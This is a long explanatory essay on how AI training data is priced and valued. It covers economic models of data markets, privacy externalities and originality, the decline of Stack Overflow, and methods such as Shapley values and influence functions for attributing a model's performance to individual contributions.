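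The assumption about bargaining matters even more. Economists often argue, following Ronald Coase, that if people can bargain freely, it doesn't matter who owns something at the start, because it ends up wherever it is worth most. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers can't promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, a firm would pay them for exclusive access and hoard the data, even though consumers owned it first. Real contracts do contain such promises, as in Google's purchase of the Spirit files.

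In Jones and Tonetti's model, intermediaries buy data from consumers and resell them in bundles. They make no profit, because a competitor could always enter the market. Jones and Tonetti couldn't assume ordinary perfect competition, since a trader who could buy data once and resell them any number of times at the market price would never stop selling. In practice the aggregators hold the archives, and competition among them may not help contributors much. In Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries*, consumers can sell the same data to several intermediaries. If the intermediaries pay well, consumers sell to all of them, the resale price falls, and the intermediaries lose money. The intermediaries foresee this and pay little, so most of the profit can go to others even when consumers are the only source of the data.

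In the model, each consumer weighs the loss of privacy when deciding whether to sell data. That makes sense for a record of someone's driving but hardly applies to a published novel. The model also assumes that the person whose privacy is at stake decides whether to sell, but the Spirit employees whose messages Google bought did not make that decision.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *is data nonrivalrous* makes a different objection, that most data are useful only to the firm that collected them. It cites interviews in which engineers and executives considered how to build a rival to Facebook from exported Facebook data, and many reasons why that wouldn't work. When the casino company Caesars went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its loyalty scheme at nearly $1 billion, but an official report warned that another company would struggle to use it. This is a fair criticism of treating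 all data alike, but it applies less to text for training models. Google wanted Spirit's files even though it doesn't run an airline, and a Reddit thread on mending a boiler is about as useful to one developer as to another.

### When rivals hold the same data

Two developers can train on the same data without using it up, but each may earn less from it because the other has it too. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) study this effect in *Data sales and data dilution*. Producers in their model use data to cut their costs, and each competes on price with one randomly drawn rival. A producer with the data can undercut a rival without it and make a profit. If both have the data, they compete the profit away and their customers get the benefit. Each producer will therefore pay less for the data as more of them hold it.

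The seller could keep the price up by promising to stop after a few sales, but buyers have no reason to believe the promise, because the seller gains by selling more once it has sold the first copies. A contract against selling the same dataset again is also hard to enforce, since the seller can rename it, combine the columns differently or add a little noise. Buyers expect further sales and offer less from the beginning, so the seller competes with its own future sales even though it has a monopoly on the data. According to the Brookings summary of *Data sales and data dilution*, the concern then becomes too little good data rather than excessive profits.

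Subscriptions discourage a seller from selling data so widely that it becomes worthless to its customers, because the seller would then lose monthly income. Liu and colleagues looked at more than 3,000 products on Datarade, an online marketplace for many kinds of data. Over 80% were available by subscription and 64% for a one-time fee, and many sellers offered both. Older and better-funded sellers leaned towards subscriptions, as the model predicts, since sellers short of cash want their money now. Liu and colleagues estimate that subscriptions benefit consumers as well as raising sellers' profits, because the extra profit pays for better data.

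For training data, this remedy works only while the seller has new data to offer, as Reddit does, because a developer that cancels keeps the model it trained. The owner of a fixed set of old photographs is in effect selling them outright, whatever the contract calls the deal.

#### Exclusive deals

Dilution also undermines the solution to the three-developer problem. Suppose the large company and the start-up compete, and the transcripts are worth only $50,000 to the large company if the start-up has them too. A seller that knew what the data was worth to each developer could collect $80,000 by selling to both, or $90,000 by selling to the large company and agreeing to keep the data from the start-up. It would choose the exclusive deal and sell a separate licence to the two-person firm, whose hotel-booking assistant competes with neither. The start-up would get no data, even though the seller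 knows enough to charge it a price it could afford.

Some of the $40,000 that the large company would lose by sharing would be a gain to callers, who could choose between two good products. A seller ignores this gain when it grants exclusivity, for the same reason that Jones and Tonetti's firms hoard data. An exclusive deal is still useful if the data don't yet exist, because the higher price may pay for making them.

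The promise of exclusivity has to be credible, though, and a bankrupt airline has an advantage because it won't be around later to break it. Since Google may pass the Spirit files on, the exclusive deal moved the decision about further sharing from the seller to the buyer, and Google has more to lose than Spirit from helping a competitor.

#### Charging buyers for harm to each other

Hossain and Chen show how badly a market with fixed prices can do when purchases harm other buyers. Suppose each of ten developers would gain $100, after paying, from its favourite dataset, or $99 from its second choice. Each purchase of a favourite costs the other nine about $11 apiece in lost business, while purchases of second choices harm nobody. Every developer buys its favourite, because that earns it $1 more whatever the others do. Each then loses $100 to the others' purchases and ends up with nothing,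 when all ten could have had $99 each.

Their remedy is for the marketplace to charge each developer for the harm its purchase does to the others and compensate it for the harm it suffers, so the payments add up to zero across the market. Buying a favourite now costs $100 more, so all ten switch to their second choice. The marketplace has to estimate the harm, but it needn't know what the data are worth to each buyer, so this is easier to run than Lindahl's scheme.

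Hossain and Chen built the example as a worst case to prove a point. Their measure of welfare also counts only the buyers' gains, not those of the people who use the buyers' products. If a developer loses business because a competitor's model got better, a charge that discourages the competitor from buying good data could leave the public worse off. Such a charge suits harms that benefit nobody, but most competition between chatbots also benefits users.

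#### Ageing and spoiled tests

Data also loses value with age, faster for some uses than for others. A 2019 tax article can still teach a model how accountants write, but it's a poor guide to this year's rates. Being first to train on new material therefore gives a developer a temporary advantage, and a seller can charge for early access even if everyone gets the material eventually.

Test questions are the clearest case of data that training does use up. Developers compare models by testing them on the same questions. Once a model has trained on the questions and answers, a high score may only show that it memorised them, so the test no longer measures that model's ability. If one buyer puts the questions on the open web, they may end up in everyone's training data. A supplier of tests has to sell only to a few careful customers or keep writing new questions.

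### Free data as a price ceiling

A developer will pay only for what a dataset adds beyond the best free alternative. Suppose a university publishes a free collection of customer-service calls, and training on it would give the large company $80,000 of the $90,000 it expected from the private transcripts. The most it will now pay for the private set is $10,000, even though the quality of the transcripts and the cost of making them haven't changed.

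This is the logic behind Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's point that free picture collections hold down the price of stock images. A price of a few cents a picture reflects how little one more stock library adds for a developer that already has billions of free pictures, even though image generators couldn't exist without pictures. Other sellers' data can also hold down the price when it is a close enough substitute.

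The price ceiling is high or absent for material without a free equivalent, such as unpublished video, a hospital's records or this morning's news. It also depends on the law, because data that is free to download can still be expensive to use. If American courts decided that training on scraped books and articles requires permission, much of the free alternative would no longer be free, and the ceiling on licensed text would rise. The opposite ruling would lower the price of archives that developers can scrape.

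Even when data are free to use, someone has paid or worked to produce them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of their own profession, which relies on American household surveys and national accounts that any economist can use. Taxpayers fund most of that work, so it can continue even if the price of the data is zero. Volunteers who write encyclopaedia articles and answer programming questions also keep the price of text down. Under this kind of pricing, a developer that profits from their work owes them nothing, however much it would have paid to have the work done.

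## What is one person's data worth when other people's data reveal the same thing?

Other people's data can lower the price of yours, just as a free dataset can, if they contain the same information. Personal data often overlap in this way because people of the same age, job and neighbourhood tend to behave alike. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers who own their data sell close to the ideal amount, but they lose privacy only through their own sales. If a colleague's data also expose you, owning your data protects you less, and you can't sell them for as much. Economists call this a data externality, an effect on other people that the buyer and seller don't take into account.

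### Two colleagues

Anna and Ruth are colleagues of the same age, with similar pay, in the same town. A company wants to predict how much each will spend on health care and offers to buy their shopping records. Their spending has a correlation of 0.9, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the two move exactly together. If you measure uncertainty by the average squared error of your best guess, knowing one woman's spending removes a share of the uncertainty about the other's equal to the square of the correlation. So if Anna's records reveal her spending exactly, they also remove 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the uncertainty about Ruth's.

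Suppose Ruth values full privacy at $10. If Anna keeps her records, Ruth won't sell her own for less than $10. But once Anna has sold, Ruth has lost $8.10 worth of privacy whether or not she sells too. Refusing would protect only the remaining $1.90 worth, so she will now sell for about that much.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) opens with a similar example and adds the buyer's side. Knowing either woman's spending is worth $5 to the company, and Anna values her privacy at $2.50. If the women's spending were unrelated, the company would buy Anna's records and leave Ruth alone, which is the best result for everyone. Because their spending is correlated, it can buy both. Ruth's sale also exposes 81% of Anna's spending, so Anna's price drops to about 48 cents. The company pays $2.38 for both sets of records, less than the $2.50 it would have paid for Anna's alone.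 It gains $10 of information and the women lose $12.50 of privacy, so a ban on the trade would have left the three of them $2.50 better off in total.

These prices depend on each woman expecting the other to sell. If each expected the other to refuse, both would refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company gets whichever outcome it prefers, which overstates its advantage. But the company could instead pay Anna her full $2.50, and Ruth would still lose $8.10 of privacy and be paid nothing.

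The 81% also depends on the records being exact. In the paper's own calculations, the data contain random error as large as the differences between people, and a correlation of 0.9 then cuts the price by about 56%.

### When the market sells too much

With more people, the price follows the same rule:

*price = v × (I − I₋)*

Here *v* is the value a person puts on privacy, *I* is how much the company knows about her if she sells, and *I₋* is how much it knows if she refuses while the other sellers go ahead. Each new seller raises *I₋*, so refusing protects less of her privacy, and her price can fall but never rise as more people sell. This depends on diminishing returns, where her data add less when the company already has more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that diminishing returns hold for the bell-shaped distributions in their model and assume it elsewhere.

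Ideally, people would sell their data when it is worth more to the company than their privacy is to them, unless the sale would reveal too much about others who want to stay private. The market produces this outcome when the data of people who want privacy is unrelated to everyone else's, which is rarely the case.

Even small correlations can do damage. The paper describes two groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group. The first group values privacy at slightly less than the information is worth to the company. If the second group values privacy at five times what the information is worth, the paper's condition implies that a correlation of 0.08 between the groups makes the market worse than no market.

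A second company bidding for the data doesn't solve the problem. People who care a little about privacy may join the service with fewer people like them, where their data sell for more. This can split users between two services when they would all be better off on one.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted go-between that would collect everyone's data and remove from the sellers' records whatever they reveal about people who refused to sell. In their model, this guarantees that the trade does no net harm. The scheme would suit shopping records better than prose, because if one novelist refused, the go-between would have to remove from every other book whatever it shared with hers, including most ordinary English vocabulary and grammar.

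People give away their data for little or nothing, and some economists infer that they don't care much about privacy. Ruth's $1.90 is a reason to doubt this, since it is the value of what she has left to protect. Her $10 may not be fixed either. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a 2013 experiment by Acquisti and colleagues, who gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap them. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 for anonymity. So the price people put on privacy depends partly on whether they think they already have it.

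### A hundred sellers for two dollars

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study how payments for data change as the number of sellers grows. In their model, a broker pays consumers for data about what they would pay for a product, then sells what it learns to the firm that makes the product. The firm uses this information to set its prices, which usually costs the consumers money. Each consumer therefore wants compensation, but only for the extra harm from sharing their own data, given what the firm could already work out from everyone else's.

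Suppose that any two people's willingness to pay has a correlation of 0.9, that people know their own willingness to pay exactly, and that a single seller would want $10. The paper's formulas then give these results.

| Number of sellers | Pay per person, names attached | Pay per person, anonymous data | Total pay, anonymous data | What the firm pays the broker for anonymous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
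| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $7 |
| 2 | $1.90 | $1.40 | $2.80 | $13 |
| 10 | $1.11 | $0.21 | $2.10 | $61 |
| 100 | $1.01 | $0.02 | $2.01 | $601 |

With two sellers and names attached, the price is Ruth's $1.90. With anonymous data, the broker pays less in total for a hundred people's data than for one person's, while its income keeps growing with the number of people. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the payment per person goes to zero and the total stays below a fixed limit, provided the data are anonymous and people's mistakes about their own preferences are independent.

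Including names affects what sellers are paid because part of what each person would pay for the firm's product is peculiar to them. A firm that knows who sold the data can charge that person a personal price. It couldn't learn the last 10% from anyone else's data, so the seller's payment never drops below $1. Anonymous data only help the firm estimate the average, and one person in a hundred adds very little to that estimate. The broker prefers to leave names out because, with a hundred sellers, it keeps about $599 without names and $566 with them.

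These low prices also depend on each consumer expecting the others to accept. A broker that couldn't count on this could approach people one at a time, paying the first the full $10 and each later person only what they would require given the earlier sales. This would cost about $19 for a hundred people, still a small share of $601.

Pretraining is more like the anonymous case. A developer wants the patterns that run through billions of pages and rarely cares who wrote each page. This strengthens the objection that payments to contributors would be tiny, because if each person gets only what their own data add, total payments also stop growing as more people contribute. Those payments are then a poor measure of the data's combined value. A rule such as the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which people could have joined, would pay more.

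### When other people's data help you

Bergemann and colleagues find that people can also share too little. Suppose patients each know roughly how much a treatment would help them, but all have the same mistaken fear of it. One patient's answers reveal nothing about another's needs, so the broker has to compensate everyone in full. Pooling the answers would expose the shared mistake and help all the patients, but it doesn't happen because the broker would lose money. Here the data are worth more together than apart, like the Welsh sentences and their English translations. Prices collapse when data duplicate each other, but much of the data that developers commission is meant to fill gaps.

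A sale can also benefit strangers directly. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a shop that passes information about a customer to an insurer, which then changes its view of similar people. If the insurer concludes that such people won't pay much for cover, some who faced a high premium get a low one. If it concludes that they will pay more, people who already had a low premium lose. Sun finds that both effects disappear when insurers compete perfectly, because premiums then depend on costs and not on what the insurer believes customers would pay. So the argument that there is too much sharing is strongest where the buyer, or whoever it sells to, has market power and uses the data against people.

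### From records to writing

The models so far fit a published novel badly because it has little privacy left to lose. Its author worries instead that thousands of similar novels make hers less useful to a developer. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) study how this affects the work people choose to do.

Dai and colleagues model a game in which a developer wants to give the best possible answer to a query. Each creator's work is an imperfect guide to that answer. It can be wrong because of the creator's own mistakes, which shrink with effort, or because of a convention or prejudice that many creators share, such as ending every love story happily. Some creators follow the convention closely, while others, whom the paper calls original, ignore it.

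1. The developer offers each creator a price per unit of effort.
2. The creators decide how much effort to make. Each further unit costs them more than the one before.
3. The developer combines all the work into its best estimate of the answer, and earns more the more precise the estimate is.

Suppose an original creator, such as a doctor who writes medical cases, adds $100 to the developer's income with each hour of work. The least she will accept for an hour rises from about $10 for the first to $100 for the tenth. Ideally, she would work ten hours. She would do so at $100 an hour, but the developer would keep nothing. At $50 an hour she works five hours, and the developer keeps $250, the most it can. Half the worthwhile work doesn't get done, because the developer can't attract a sixth hour without raising the rate for the first five.

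When a large crowd of creators all follow the same convention, their work is mostly repetition, so even in an ideal world the developer would want little from each of them. The developer still has a reason to underpay them, but their effort falls only to about 79% of the ideal. At that point, the value of a little more work from any of them has risen by nearly 60%, so the developer stops cutting. The doctor's next hour, by contrast, is worth $100 however few hours she has worked, so the developer keeps cutting until it has halved her effort.

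Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. Compared with more typical creators, original creators are paid further below the rate that would lead them to produce the right amount of work, though their rate isn't necessarily lower. The shortfall comes from the developer's power to set the price, and similarity between creators only determines who bears most of it.

#### The same low price, opposite results

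The privacy models and this one both produce low prices, but people sell too much data in the privacy models and create too little in this one. After Anna sells her data, Ruth is offered $1.90 for hers instead of $10, but she also gives up only $1.90 worth of privacy by selling, so she accepts. If a thousand other writers cover a subject, the price of one more essay falls too, but the essay takes just as long to write. A writer who needs $10 for it won't write it for $1.90.

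Acemoglu and colleagues treat data as something people already have, whereas Dai and colleagues treat data as something people must make. A memoir fits both descriptions, because it records facts about people's lives and someone has to write it. When it is sold, the writer's family may lose privacy without being asked, and the price may still be too low for anyone to write another memoir.

#### How far to trust the halving

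The result depends on the developer paying by the unit. In the model it can observe effort, so it could instead make the doctor a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $500 for ten hours' work. She would just about accept, and the developer would keep $500 instead of $250. All the worthwhile work would get done, though the doctor would gain nothing from it. Dai and colleagues accept that a fixed fee combined with an hourly rate would fix the shortfall, but object that creators would have to pay the developer up front. An ordinary commission at a set price avoids that upfront payment. But the developer would need to know each creator's costs, which it usually doesn't, so some underpayment would probably remain.

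The model also has a single developer, whereas in practice several developers hire experts, and a doctor with two offers doesn't have to accept $50. The halving is therefore better read as what happens without competition than as an estimate for today's market. The broader claim, that a powerful buyer gets less original work than would be worth having, holds even if the buyer has only some market power.

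Dai and colleagues find that creators make no effort if developers can take their work for free, but only because creators in the model have no other income. Novelists wrote for readers long before developers wanted their books, and most still do. Their incentive to write depends on whether the AI product takes their readers away.

### Better models and more similar writing

In the second half of the paper, time passes and creators use AI themselves. The developer's stocks of original and conventional data both lose value with age unless new work replaces them. As the model improves, the conventional creators rely on it more, and their errors become more alike.

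As similar work accumulates, each additional piece adds almost nothing. If the developer could pay original creators separately, it would keep paying them well. But Dai and colleagues assume that it can't tell original creators from conventional ones and offers everyone the same price. The share of original creators among the sellers then limits that price. If nine in ten sellers are conventional, the limit approaches a tenth of what original work is worth. Original creators with better options leave, and their leaving doesn't push the price back up.

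The developer then has only conventional data, and more of it stops helping. Averaging a million reviews removes the reviewers' individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all share. If the shared error and the creators' exposure to it are both 1, the formula limits the model's precision to 1 when creators don't use AI. If they do use it, and the shared error grows by 2 for each unit of precision the model gains, the limit drops to 0.5. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". It differs from model collapse, the decline observed in models trained on their own output, because here people keep producing new work.

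This result depends on several assumptions, and the single price matters most. Dai and colleagues admit that without it the original creators would stay. Developers already pay specialists much more than general annotators, so the trap looks more plausible for text they buy in bulk from a platform than for work they commission. The model also assumes that the developer cares only about immediate profit, while real developers spend heavily on AI models they will release years later. Finally, it leaves out training on tasks with checkable results, such as programming, where passing tests is evidence of a right answer whatever habits programmers share.

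### Stack Overflow

The best-known case of human contributions declining is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free. AI developers have trained models on its archive. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026), users asked about 200,000 questions a month at the peak around 2014. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) puts the latest monthly figure 99% below that peak.

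The number of questions on Stack Overflow peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* shows with the site's own data. The only count for November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, is 108,563, from *Stack Overflow Is Dead*, a blog post by the software company TMS Outsource. If that is right, nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT, at about 7% a year. Since then the number has dropped by roughly 70% a year. A change that abrupt is hard to explain without chatbots, even if the site was already losing people for other reasons. Stack Overflow expected AI tools to bring a surge of new questions, but it never came.

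Dai and colleagues cite Stack Overflow as a warning sign, and it shows that an AI product can remove people's reason for making the public work it learned from. But it is weak evidence for the rest of their argument. Nobody paid the people who used the site, so a falling price can't have driven them off. They had a quicker way to get an answer. The number of questions also doesn't show whether the remaining ones are more alike or more original than the old ones. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), which Dai and colleagues also cite, is more relevant to professional writers. It found that the AI summaries in Google's search results draw visitors away from the publishers whose articles they summarise, and many publishers earn income from those visitors.

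Programmers now type many of their questions into a chatbot, so the questions go to the company that runs it instead of to the public. If public answers keep getting scarcer, free text will hold down the price of new expert work less than it does now, at least on subjects too recent for the old archive to cover.

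## Can anyone measure what one contribution added to a model?

Suppose a developer offered to pay a programmer for whatever their Stack Overflow answers had added to its model. Measuring that by training the model again without the answers would cost about as much as training it the first time. As with the nurse's blog, retraining might also show no difference, because the model had learned the same things from other people's answers. The developer and the programmer would then have to agree how to share the credit before anyone could be paid.

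### Two ways to share the credit

Both standard definitions need a score *v* for a model trained on any chosen set of contributions. Write *N* for the full set. The leave-one-out value of contribution *i* is the score lost by removing it:

*LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)*

The Shapley value comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953 on sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Imagine the contributions arriving one at a time, and note how much the score rises when *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival:

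*φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of contributions that leaves out *i*. Here *n* is the total number of contributions and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

With two works, A and B, there are only two orders, so the arithmetic is easy.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out pays | Shapley pays |
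|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 each | 5.5 each |
| Identical | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 each | 5 each |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 each | 5 each |

In the first case, A adds 10 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, which averages 5.5. Leave-one-out treats each work as if it had arrived last, so it pays out 2 in total and leaves the other 9 unpaid. If the works are identical, it pays nothing for either, though a model with neither would score 10 lower. The last case is like the Welsh sentences and their English translations. Removing either work loses the full 10, so leave-one-out would pay out 20 when there is only 10 to share.

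### What the Shapley value settles

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The payments add up to the total (efficiency). Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same payment (symmetry). A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing (null player). If the score is the sum of two tests, each contributor's payment is the sum of the payments the two tests would give separately (linearity).

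*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this uniqueness removes any doubt about which rule to use, which is true for people who accept the axioms. An experiment can show that A alone is worth 10, but not that A and B should split their 9 overlapping points equally. The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, which ignores effort. The Welsh writer and the translator would get $500 each, and the translator could object that hours should count without making a mathematical mistake.

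Someone also has to decide who counts as a contributor. Suppose the developer joins A and B as a third party, and nothing works without its engineers and computers. Over the six possible orders, the developer averages 7 of the 11 points, and A and B average 2 each. A's share drops from 5.5 to 2, though A is as useful as before.

A contribution's measured value also depends on what the model is scored on. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues scored training texts by how much they helped a small model predict a piece of mathematics, scientific papers received far more credit than their share of the collection, and general web pages scored near zero. A test of everyday conversation would presumably have given a different ranking. For Lanier's purposes, the right score would be the money a model earns, but measuring each contribution that way would require knowing the revenue of many versions of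 the model that were never built.

### An early royalty scheme

The same lead author, with different colleagues, has proposed a way to turn Shapley values into payments. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, would have copyright owners share the revenue from each picture or text that a model produces. It works like this:

1. A customer pays for a generated picture, *x*.
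2. For every combination *S* of copyright owners, the developer trains a model on their works plus public-domain material, and calculates the probability *p* that this model would produce the same picture.
3. The score of the combination is *v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)]*, where *p_∅* comes from a model trained on public-domain material alone.
4. Each owner receives a share of the revenue in proportion to its Shapley value, with negative values raised to zero.

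The logarithm is appealing because it measures how much information about the picture the owners' works supplied. It also affects how the money is divided. Suppose one painter's works make the picture 100 times as probable, another's make it 10 times as probable, and both together make it 1,000 times as probable. With the logarithm, the first painter gets two-thirds of the money. If the score were the probability itself, the first painter would get about 55%. The price customers pay for a picture doesn't show which score to use, so neither division is obviously right.

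In one test, the four owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the starting model had learned from the rest of a large art collection. The painter whose style the picture resembled got the largest share, and pictures that mixed styles produced mixed shares. For pictures that resembled none of the four, the shares were nearly equal. Wang, Deng and colleagues count this as a success because no painter gains unfairly. But the scheme only divides a payment and doesn't determine its size. Without a separate rule for that, the four painters would split the fee for a picture that none of them influenced.

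Four owners can be combined in 16 ways, and each new owner doubles that number, so twenty owners can be combined in more than a million ways. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and warn that very small ones would receive tiny and unreliable shares. They also assume that owners don't pad their collections to earn more.

### Estimating without retraining

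With millions of contributors, a developer can only estimate each one's effect from a model it has already trained. Researchers call this attribution. Most methods use gradients. A document's gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, showing in which direction and how strongly training on that document would change the parameter.

#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what removing one document would do to a given output:

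*influence = g_output · H⁻¹ · g_document*

The two *g*s are the gradients of the output and the document. *H*, the Hessian, describes how quickly the training error rises when the parameters move.

For example, a model with one parameter, trained to lie as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, settles at 5. The 9 pulls the parameter upwards with a strength of 4, and the three numbers together hold it in place with a strength of 3, so removing the 9 should lower it by an estimated 4/3, to about 3.67. The true value without the 9 is 3. The estimated drop is too small because it still counts the 9 among the numbers holding the parameter in place. Dividing the drop by 1 − 1/3 corrects this, giving a drop of 2 and a value of exactly 3.

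In a large collection, each document does so little to hold the model's parameters in place that the correction hardly matters. Neural networks cause two other difficulties. Their error doesn't curve smoothly up from one lowest point, as it does in the example with three numbers, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The Hessian is also enormous, because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 64 billion billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) adds that computing gradients for all the training data costs about as much as one pass of training, often over $1 million.

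#### TRAK and LoGra

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, makes the problem small enough to solve in three steps:

1. It replaces the network, close to its trained parameters, with a much simpler linear model that takes the gradients as its inputs.
2. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks the list of numbers drastically while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are.
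3. It applies the known leave-one-out formula for the simple model, including a correction like the one for the 9.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK by training many models on random subsets of the data and checking whether TRAK's scores predicted how the models' outputs differed. On an image classifier and a small language model, it did as well as methods that train thousands of models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. A later mathematical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), found that the third step adds almost no error. The first step adds a lot, but the scores still separate very influential data from data that hardly matter. The second step can make the scores unreliable if it shrinks the gradients too far.

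LoGra, from Choe and colleagues, reduces the computation and memory needed for the second step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a matrix that cut each gradient to about 4,000 numbers would fill 128 terabytes. LoGra instead separately shrinks the two much shorter lists from which each layer's gradient is built, the signals going into the layer and the error signals coming back. Its matrices take up about one gigabyte. The developer stores the shrunken gradients once, then traces an output by searching for the most similar ones. On a model of that size and a billion tokens of data, LoGra handled up to 6,500 times as much data per second as the only earlier method that could run at that scale. Choe and colleagues want to use it to credit data providers, but the billion tokens in this test are less than a thousandth of a large pretraining collection.

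#### Shapley values within one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues calculate their scores while the model trains. At each step, the training program updates the model on a small batch of documents. Because each update is tiny, the resulting improvement on a test text is approximately a sum with one term for each document, so the document's Shapley value for that step is just its own term. Adding these up over the whole run gives

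*valueᵢ ≈ Σ over steps (step size × g_test · gᵢ)*

A more exact version subtracts credit when other documents in the batch push the model the same way, so copies share the credit. The simple version adds almost nothing to the training time, and the more exact one roughly doubles it. On a small GPT-2 model, about 16% of the training texts had negative values. With those texts removed, the model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same error.

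This method measures a document's value to the actual finished model, whereas the retraining version averages over all the models that might have resulted. But its scores also depend on when the model sees each document. Two identical documents in different batches can get different scores, because the model has already learned from the first by the time it reaches the second.

The developer also has to choose the test texts before training begins. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) identifies this as a key limitation when the tests become known only afterwards. If the developer saved copies of the model during training and kept the data, it could compute rough scores later. The voice actor's recordings could then earn credit for a use nobody had thought of.

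### How well the estimates hold up

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods on a case where they knew the right answers. They further trained a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about 50 invented computer functions, each of which always returns one fixed value. They then asked the model for those values and checked whether the methods ranked the relevant documents first. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a method finds.

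TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian with less computation, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the questions, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. Ordinary word-matching search did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

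This happens because a document's gradient is strongest where the model predicts badly. Once 50 documents have taught the model a fact, it almost perfectly predicts the words that state the fact. If it gives the right token a probability *p*, the standard gradient is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of the log-odds, log [*p*/(1 − *p*)]. At *p* = 0.99, the standard gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, and unrelated words determine most of the document's score. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. Together these changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, and from 0.01 to 1.00 in one hard setting.

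That is a large improvement, but each of the 50 documents still has a leave-one-out value close to zero, because the model could learn the fact from the other 49.

#### Checking against real retraining

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of an example's effect with the results of retraining. The researchers dropped one example from one training step, repeated everything after it, and measured the change in the finished model. They studied methods that follow the course of training, as Shapley values within one run do. These methods usually assume the simplest update rule, stochastic gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's updates according to its past gradients. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is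 no better than chance. The ranges cover different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters.

| Model | Usual assumption | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.02–0.53 | 0.09–0.79 |
| GPT-2, further trained on encyclopaedia text | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), trained on instructions | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

Wang, Mittal and colleagues had considered the simpler rule an effective stand-in, but these results suggest that it loses a lot. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) proposes a version of their method for Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Even after the correction, the estimates get worse at high learning rates and for examples used long before the end of training, because small errors build up with every later step. Pretraining takes many steps, so scores would be least reliable for contributors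 whose text came early.

Different methods also disagree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of evidence, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds of evidence was low and changed with the task. Two honest auditors using different methods could therefore send the money to different people. An earlier comparison, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), found that no method was best at everything and that simple alternatives sometimes did as well.

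There is already a proposal to set prices this way. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, combine leave-one-out, influence and Shapley estimates with a measure of text quality into a score between 0 and 1, and then set

*price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)*

where β determines how much quality matters. If β is 1, the best source earns twice as much per token as the worst, and a source that harms the model still earns the base price. In their very small trial, a simple classifier stood in for the language model. The influence scores ran opposite to measured usefulness in several subject areas. The leave-one-out scores did well, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same stand-in to calculate the scores and to judge them.

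### When identical runs differ

Besides being expensive, retraining gives different results from run to run, even with the same settings, because the training program starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. Suppose a model's test score typically varies by 0.1 points between runs, and one contributor's work adds 0.01. A developer would need about 800 runs with the work and 800 without it to detect that difference with reasonable confidence. If the work added 1 point, one run of each would be enough.

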